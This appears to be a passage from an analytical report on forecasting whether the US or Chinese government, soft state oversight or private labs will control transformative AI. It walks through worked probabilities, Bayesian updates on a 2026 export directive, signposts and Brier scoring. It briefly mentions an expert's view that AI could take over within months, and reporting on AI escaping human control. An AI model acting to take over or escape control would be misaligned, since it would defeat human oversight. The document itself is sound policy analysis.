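- An indispensable lab resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- A crisis breaks out over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
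- Leading labs come to rely on foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways Beijing won't accept.

Even then, the Review expects officials to start with stricter licences, compulsory government access, control over computing and direct instructions to the lab. It treats these as alternatives to nationalisation, and legally they are. But if the government told the lab when to train and had a copy of the model to use freely, the project would be a centralised state project under this report's definition.

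China's government could also centralise faster than the US government. Its state-owned companies are already expanding their computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for national monitoring and allocation of computing power. Chinese courts would also do little to constrain it.

In the earlier four-step calculation, with an 80% chance at each step, removing the step that involves Congress and the courts raises the total from 41% to 51%. But Chinese officials may be harder to convince of the danger. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they largely see AI as powerful but governable. If the chance of convincing them is 65% instead of 80%, the total falls to about 42%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why easier legal conditions don't make a Chinese project much more likely if the leadership sees less need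 for one.

China is therefore probably about as likely as the United States to centralise before transformative AI arrives, or slightly more likely. The estimate for China is much more uncertain, because outsiders know less about what its leadership thinks and none of the published estimates described earlier gives a separate figure for China.

### One project can prompt another

The chances of the United States and China centralising are also linked. If the United States merged its labs, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that American AI had become a weapons programme and do the same. A Chinese project would strengthen Aschenbrenner's security argument in Washington. Some events, such as an AI-enabled attack on both countries, could push both governments in the same direction.

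The US and China could each respond to a government project that the other hasn't begun. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit its use of important AI. American analysts often describe Chinese labs as nationalised in all but name.

Suppose the United States has a 30% chance of starting a centralised project before transformative AI arrives, and China has a 60% chance of starting one if the United States does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. China's overall chance is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. The chance that both countries start one is 30% of 60%, or 18%. Treating the two decisions as independent would give 30% of 32%, or about 10%, which is too low.

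| Outcome | Linked decisions | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both centralise | 18% | 10% |
| Only the United States | 12% | 20% |
| Only China | 14% | 22% |
| Neither | 56% | 48% |

Treating the decisions as independent understates the chance of two rival state projects by almost half. It also overstates the chance of at least one, giving 52% instead of 44%. On these estimates, reliable news of a Chinese project should raise the forecast for an American one from 30% to 56% (the 18% chance of both divided by the 32% chance of a Chinese one).

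Better communication could weaken the link, because an official who can ask about a rumour is less likely to act on it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel. For now, the channel is too weak to change the forecast much.

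### Projects that several countries share

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban large training runs outside it unless the project approved them.

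The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would own the models, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and a switch that could shut down the data centres.

This would be a centralised state project run by several governments, even though companies would do the work. It might not count as US-led in the IAPS workshop, because the US government couldn't deploy the finished model without its partners' consent.

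Washington might accept these limits to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make chips, or to start a rival project. The author thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself explosively, but doubts that they will expect this. The author has become less sure that such a project is desirable. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the organisation doesn't currently plan to continue most of this work.

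Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to expect a national project instead. If a private company were about to become powerful enough to act as a world government, its own government would probably take control in a hurry, without inviting allies. Countries would therefore have to form an alliance before this emergency, even though the emergency is what would make their leaders want one.

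*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI in private companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and foreign shareholders would have a financial reason to hold it to that promise. Bostrom says the present system already roughly resembles this arrangement. With ordinary regulation, the arrangement would count as lab-led development. But he would also let the host government halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. If those powers were binding, the outcome would be soft nationalisation.

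No government appears to have taken a concrete step towards an Intelsat-style project. The American talks with China are about risks and incidents, and China isn't among the project's proposed founders, although it could join later. Anthropic's stock listing in November moved the industry a little closer to Bostrom's model, but that was the company's decision. The US government's June order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models was a step away from it. The chance of an international state project is probably no more than a few percent, and lower if transformative AI arrives in 2027, since treaties take time.

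### How different is a worldwide estimate?

Leaving other countries aside, the worldwide estimate of who controls the first system is an average of the American and Chinese estimates, weighted by each country's chance of building it first. The table shows the worldwide chance of a state project under different assumptions about China, assuming a 30% chance if the United States is first.

| Chance that China is first | Worldwide, if a Chinese winner is 30% likely to be a state project | If 50% likely | If 70% likely |
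|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| 15% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The middle column seems the most reasonable. China is behind and short of chips, so if it wins, the state is more likely than usual to have pooled the country's computing. DeepSeek has shown that a private Chinese lab can also catch up through clever engineering, which is evidence against the last column. With a 10–15% chance that China is first, the worldwide estimate is only two or three points above the American one.

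The probability of lab-led development could change more. A Chinese winner that wasn't a state project would almost certainly be under soft nationalisation, so almost all lab-led outcomes would be American victories. If the probability of lab-led development were 40% given an American victory, a 15% chance of a Chinese victory would reduce the worldwide probability to about 34%.

The probability that any government starts a centralised project in time is much higher, at 44% in the example above. That is 14 points more than for the United States alone, because a Chinese project counts even if an American company builds superintelligence first.

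## How to turn the evidence into a four-way split

A four-way split needs three numbers: the chance that transformative AI arrives by a stated date, the chance of a state project if it does, and the chance of soft state control if it arrives without such a project. The example below uses 85%, 34% and 70% to illustrate the method, not as a recommended forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. For the state project, she uses the 34% from the IAPS workshop. She gives seven-tenths of the remaining 66% to soft nationalisation and the rest to lab-led development.

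| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised state project | 0.85 × 0.34 | 29% |
| Soft nationalisation | 0.85 × 0.66 × 0.70 | 39% |
| Lab-led development | 0.85 × 0.66 × 0.30 | 17% |
| No transformative AI by the end of 2035 | 1 − 0.85 | 15% |

Dividing the probability in steps guarantees that the total is 100%. When people estimate each outcome separately, their estimates often don't add up to 100%. In July 2025, Metaculus had separate questions on whether a non-profit, a government project or a for-profit company would develop the first AGI, and the forecasts were 8%, 11% and 90%, which add up to 109%. The workshop's participants were more consistent. For seven of the 11, the estimates for the five kinds of state project added up exactly to their overall estimate. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight.

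All three inputs are open to challenge. The 34% is for AIR-10 in the United States, but the forecaster is applying it to transformative AI anywhere. The 85% is high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039 if they ever do. Multiplying the two gives about 20%. The survey's definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the experts answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Still, someone who trusts that panel would get a very different split, even with the same views about control.

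| Chance of transformative AI by 2035 | State project | Soft nationalisation | Lab-led | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29% | 39% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% | 17% | 23% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 80% |

The 70% has no published source. One way to check it is against the earlier calculation, in which development has a 25% chance each year of moving from lab-led to soft nationalisation. If soft control is a stage on the way to a state project, its share of the futures without a state project is about 42% at the end of 2028, 71% at the end of 2031 and 87% at the end of 2035. So 70% suits a forecaster who expects transformative AI around 2031 but is much too high for one who expects it in 2028.

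### The same beliefs under other definitions

The forecaster can change her split by reclassifying an outcome, even if her view of what will happen stays the same. Nine points of the workshop's 34% for a state project are for a private lab that voluntarily signs a contract to build the system for the government. Many people would call that soft nationalisation, because the lab stays private and agreed to the terms. If she reclassifies those nine points, the state project falls to 25%, or 21% after she multiplies by the 85%.

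She has to move the nine points as a block. If she replaces 34% with 25% and divides the remaining 75% in the old proportions, about two points of the final split go to lab-led development. That would be wrong, because officials control the training in all the futures those nine points cover.

| What counts | State project | Soft nationalisation | Lab-led | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
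| The definitions used so far | 29% | 39% | 17% | 15% |
| A voluntary contractor counts as soft | 21% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Only government labs and nationalised companies count as a state project | 7% | 61% | 17% | 15% |
| Nearly any oversight counts as soft (95% of what remains after a state project) | 29% | 53% | 3% | 15% |

The forecaster expects the same events in every row, but her probability of a state project ranges from 7% to 29% and her probability of lab-led development from 3% to 17%. Many public disagreements about nationalisation are no larger than these ranges.

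Definitions matter even more for people with short timelines. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a government that wanted to build AIR-10 within a few years would almost certainly have to rely on private talent, through a contractor or a consortium. It could build its own laboratory only if the system arrived later. An early state project would therefore probably involve a contractor or a consortium, and people disagree about how to classify those arrangements.

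### How timing changes the split

The workshop's 34% covers every arrival date up to 2035. To separate early dates from late ones, we can assume that in each year the government has a 10% chance of starting a centralised project, if it hasn't already. The chance that it starts one within *n* years is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If AI is one year from the decisive threshold, the chance that centralisation comes first is 10%. At three years it is 27%, and at nine years (the end of 2035) it is 61%.

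The 10% is an assumption, but it is close to what forecasts imply. The Metaculus estimate for government control of an AI company before 2029 works out to about 10% a year, as calculated earlier. The 40% price that Octagon AI gave for Kalshi's contract in April 2026 works out to about 13% a year. Both questions cover government control of any AI company for any reason, so they may overstate the chance of a project that builds the decisive system.

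Nobody knows how many years are left before superintelligence, so the forecaster has to average over several possible dates. As of November 2026, opinions differ widely. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, but it also describes many sceptics.

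This comparison uses two simplified sets of timelines, both of which assume arrival by the end of 2035. The short set gives a 60% chance that the threshold is one year away, 30% that it is three years away and 10% that it is nine years away. The long set swaps the 60% and the 10%. If centralisation has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the probability that it comes first is 20% on the short timelines and 46% on the long ones. The workshop's 34% lies between them.

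Soft control can arrive faster than nationalisation. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* accepts that nationalisation is too clumsy to be realistic on short timelines, but points out that governments have many other ways to take control. Suppose governments have a 25% chance each year of gaining binding soft powers, independently of a state project, and that a state project takes precedence if both happen. Suppose also that the person with short timelines is 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2035, and the person with long timelines is only 50% sure.

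| | State project | Soft nationalisation | Lab-led | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, if it arrives | 20% | 30% | 50% | – |
| Long timelines, if it arrives | 46% | 36% | 18% | – |
| Short timelines, overall | 19% | 28% | 48% | 5% |
| Long timelines, overall | 23% | 18% | 9% | 50% |

The two people give almost the same overall probability of a state project, 19% and 23%, but they disagree about nearly everything else. One thinks a lab will probably win before the government acts. The other thinks the government has a good chance of acting in time, but doubts that there will be anything decisive to control by 2035. Publishing only the overall figure hides this disagreement.

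These figures assume that a project started before the threshold also takes over the decisive training run. If the project needs a year to get going, the chances at one, three and nine years fall to 0%, 19% and 57%. A constant rate also leaves out the elections of 2028 and 2032, which workshop participants thought would make the outcome harder to predict.

### When faster progress helps the state

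The most important assumption is that the yearly chance of centralisation stays the same however capable AI becomes. Aschenbrenner would reject it, since he expects officials to act when they become frightened. The middle column of the next table represents his view, with a chance of 2% in an ordinary year and 40% in the last year before the threshold.

| Years to the threshold | 10% every year | 2% a year, then 40% in the last year | 2% a year, then a last year that depends on speed |
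|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Three | 27% | 42% | 42% |
| Nine | 61% | 49% | 32% |
| Average, short timelines | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| Average, long timelines | 46% | 46% | 38% |

Timing now hardly matters. The average chance is 42% for short timelines and 46% for long ones, because most of the chance falls in the final year, which every timeline has. Long timelines still give the higher figure because they add several ordinary years in which the government might also act. A yearly chance that rises with capability can narrow this gap without reversing it.

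The conclusion reverses only if speed itself alarms officials or slow progress reassures them. In the last column, the final-year chance is 60% if superintelligence takes one year, 40% if it takes three and 20% if it takes nine, because officials may by then be used to very capable systems. With these figures, a state project is more likely on short timelines (52%) than on long ones (38%). If the final-year chance on a nine-year timeline were 40% instead, the total chance for that timeline would be 49%, so faster progress would make a state project more likely only if the chance on a one-year timeline exceeded 49%.

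Events in 2026 give little support for a number that high. In the month after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, the government gave the labs a deadline for hiring auditors and took no acknowledged power over training. The middle column is a reasonable concession to Aschenbrenner, but a forecaster who uses the last column should explain why the next warning would have a much larger effect than this one did.

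### Updating on the June 2026 export directive

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the split after a new event. She estimates how probable the event was under each outcome, multiplies each estimate by the probability she had given that outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. She could apply this to the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, defining the event as a binding government order during 2026 that restricts access to a leading model. Suppose she held the split from the worked example on 1 June 2026.

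Such an order seems most probable, at about 40%, if the country is heading for soft nationalisation, because a government that ends up with binding powers over the labs will probably have started to use some by 2026. If the country is heading for a state project, the probability is 35%. If the labs will still be in charge when transformative AI arrives, 20% seems fair. It isn't lower because the order was easy to issue and needed no new law or general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter to one company, signed by the commerce secretary, that required a licence before foreigners could have the models. If transformative AI isn't coming by 2035, the probability of such an order is 25%, because governments will still worry about hacking tools.

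Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government also withdrew the order within three weeks. A quick reversal is more likely if officials don't intend to keep control, so the forecaster should update again, toward that view.

| Outcome | Before June | Chance of the order | After the order | Chance of a reversal within a month | After the reversal |
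|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project | 29% | 35% | 31% | 50% | 25% |
| Soft nationalisation | 39% | 40% | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Lab-led | 17% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 13% |
| No transformative AI | 15% | 25% | 11% | 80% | 15% |

For soft nationalisation, the first update is 0.39 × 0.40, or about 0.16. The four products add up to 0.33, and 0.16 is 48% of that.

The order distinguishes soft nationalisation from lab-led development fairly well. It was twice as probable under soft nationalisation, so the odds in favour of soft nationalisation double from 2.3:1 to 4.7:1. Its odds against a state project barely change, from about 1.4:1 to 1.6:1, because a government on its way to a state project would probably restrict access to models too. The Cairo Review puts restrictions of this kind in the second of its three stages, well before anyone would consider hard nationalisation. A state project differs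 from soft nationalisation in giving officials authority over training and possession of the model, and the order gave them neither.

Only the ratios between the four probabilities in the table matter, so the forecaster doesn't need to get their absolute values right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey that closed on 10 June, two days before the order. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Compared with those forecasts, the numbers in the table are probably too high, but halving all four would leave the result unchanged.

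The ratios are still guesses, and uncertainty about the government's motive is a reason to bring them closer together. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government hasn't published the order, so much of what outsiders know about its reasoning comes from Anthropic. If the real motive was the administration's quarrel with the company, the order was about equally probable under every outcome and she should hardly update.

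### Common errors

The most common mistake is mixing conditional and unconditional figures. The 25% chance of AGI by 2039 in the April and May survey assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so quoting it without that condition overstates the experts' estimate by five points. In the worked example, the state project has a 34% chance if transformative AI arrives and a 29% chance overall. Either figure is correct if the forecaster says whether it is conditional, but only the 29% can go in the same list as the 15% chance of no transformative AI.

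Counting an argument twice is harder to spot. The workshop's participants had already weighed the government's slowness and the historical record, so a forecaster who starts from their 34% would count both twice if she took off ten points because governments are slow and added ten because the state built the atomic bomb. She should adjust only for what she believes and they didn't, such as a much earlier arrival date. The timing model can help with this, but if she replaces the 34% with the model's 20%, she mustn't subtract anything more for speed.

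It is easy to double-count news in the same way. The Cairo Review's judgment that soft nationalisation is already under way relies partly on the June directive. A forecaster who has already updated on the directive should treat the article as an interpretation of it and update little further.

A vague category can also include outcomes that belong in another, which inflates its probability. In July 2025, with seven traders, Manifold's question about an AI "Manhattan Project" in the United States or China stood at 34% for 2026 and 77% for 2030. It counts almost any single government project of $10 billion or more, including one for AI safety. Using the 77% as the probability of a state project would more than double the workshop's figure, mostly because of the question's wording. A forecaster can test a category by describing a plausible future that involves the government but falls outside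 it. If she can't think of one for soft nationalisation, her definition is too loose.

Nobody knows enough to justify decimal places in these probabilities. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident" in their timelines. Less than three months later, the speed-up at Anthropic was well above what their model had predicted, and they reached no firm conclusion about why. Metaculus' median date for the first general AI also moved, from February 2033 in June to November 2030 by October. When the inputs can shift this much in a few months, a split of 28.9%, 39.3%, 16.8% and 15.0% is no better than 30%, 40%, 15% and 15%.

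### How to give a range

The workshop's 90% interval for a state project ran from 11% to 61%. Multiplying by an 85% chance that superintelligence arrives gives 9–52%. Publishing a few complete splits is clearer than publishing a separate range for each outcome. If the state project's probability is at the bottom of its range, the probability of at least one other outcome must be higher, and separate ranges don't show which.

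| Chance of a state project if transformative AI arrives | State project | Soft nationalisation | Lab-led | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 53% | 23% | 15% |
| 34% | 29% | 39% | 17% | 15% |
| 61% | 52% | 23% | 10% | 15% |

She should then say what would move her from one row to another. Moving from the first row to the last might require a president who wants a single project and a Congress that gives him the legal power.

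Some people doubt that a range around the probability of a one-off event means much. The workshop's report cites analysts who would ask participants for such ranges only to make them think about what could change their minds, and would then discard the numbers. Even readers who share that doubt should find the exercise worthwhile, because it produces a list of events that could change their estimates.

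### Signposts

A signpost is an event that would change the forecast, and it is best chosen before anyone knows whether it will happen. Otherwise it is easy to interpret whatever the government does next as confirming the forecast. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, written with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes one procedure. The organisers and a group of experts identified what would drive or indicate each scenario and ranked these factors. They then looked for government policies and agreements between labs that could bear on the top twenty or so, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Many of the questions were conditional, asking for the chance of a policy response if a warning shot occurs and if it doesn't.

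Conditional questions suit this topic because the three control outcomes differ mainly in how the state reacts to a shock. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that Congress gives officials a veto over training within six months of a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and then the chance that it does so by the same date if there is no attack. If the two estimates are nearly equal, she doesn't believe that fear drives state control.

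Each signpost needs a deadline and a probability under each outcome. The numbers below are again invented.

| Signpost, by the end of 2027 | If state project | If soft nationalisation | If lab-led | If no transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab defies the Super Intelligence Force and loses contracts, chips or a release | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Officials order a lab to stop a frontier training run | 40% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
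| The government obtains the weights of an unreleased frontier model to use freely | 40% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The first row would help separate soft nationalisation from lab-led development, but not from a state project, because the event is equally likely under both kinds of state control. The last row best separates soft nationalisation from a state project.

A signpost that fails to appear is also evidence. Suppose the forecaster holds the split that followed the June reversal, 25%, 47%, 13% and 15%. If officials order a lab to stop a training run, the state project rises from 25% to 49% and lab-led development falls from 13% to 1%. If 2027 ends without such an order, the state project falls to 19% and lab-led development rises to 16%. The second change is smaller because she already thought the order unlikely. Forecasters who update only on dramatic news will gradually put too much probability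 on a state project, because they never lower it after uneventful years.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a four-way split, the forecaster counts the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, subtracts her probability for each, and adds up the squares of the differences. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If soft nationalisation happens, the worked example scores 0.29² + 0.61² + 0.17² + 0.15², or 0.51.

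| Forecast | If state project | If soft nationalisation | If lab-led | If no transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (29%, 39%, 17%, 15%) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 25% for each outcome | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 91% for a state project, 3% for each of the others | 0.01 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The worked example scores better than equal guesses if the state ends up with either kind of control, and worse otherwise. The near-certain forecast scores very well in one case and very badly in the other three. Under the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually believes.

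A single result can't show whether she was skilled or lucky, and it may not come until 2035. The signposts partly solve this problem, because twenty questions with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 would give her an average score within two years and show whether she consistently expects too much or too little from the government. She should also score the two steps separately, because if no transformative AI arrives by 2035, that result counts for or against her 85% but doesn't test her views about who would have controlled it.

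On Manifold's nationalisation question, a case that is still unclear 30 days after the deadline counts as a no. A four-way split has no such natural default, so the forecaster could name a judge in advance to decide what happened and allow the judge to divide borderline cases. For instance, if officials controlled training but their right to use the model was in dispute, the judge could count the outcome as 50% soft nationalisation and 50% state project when scoring the forecast.
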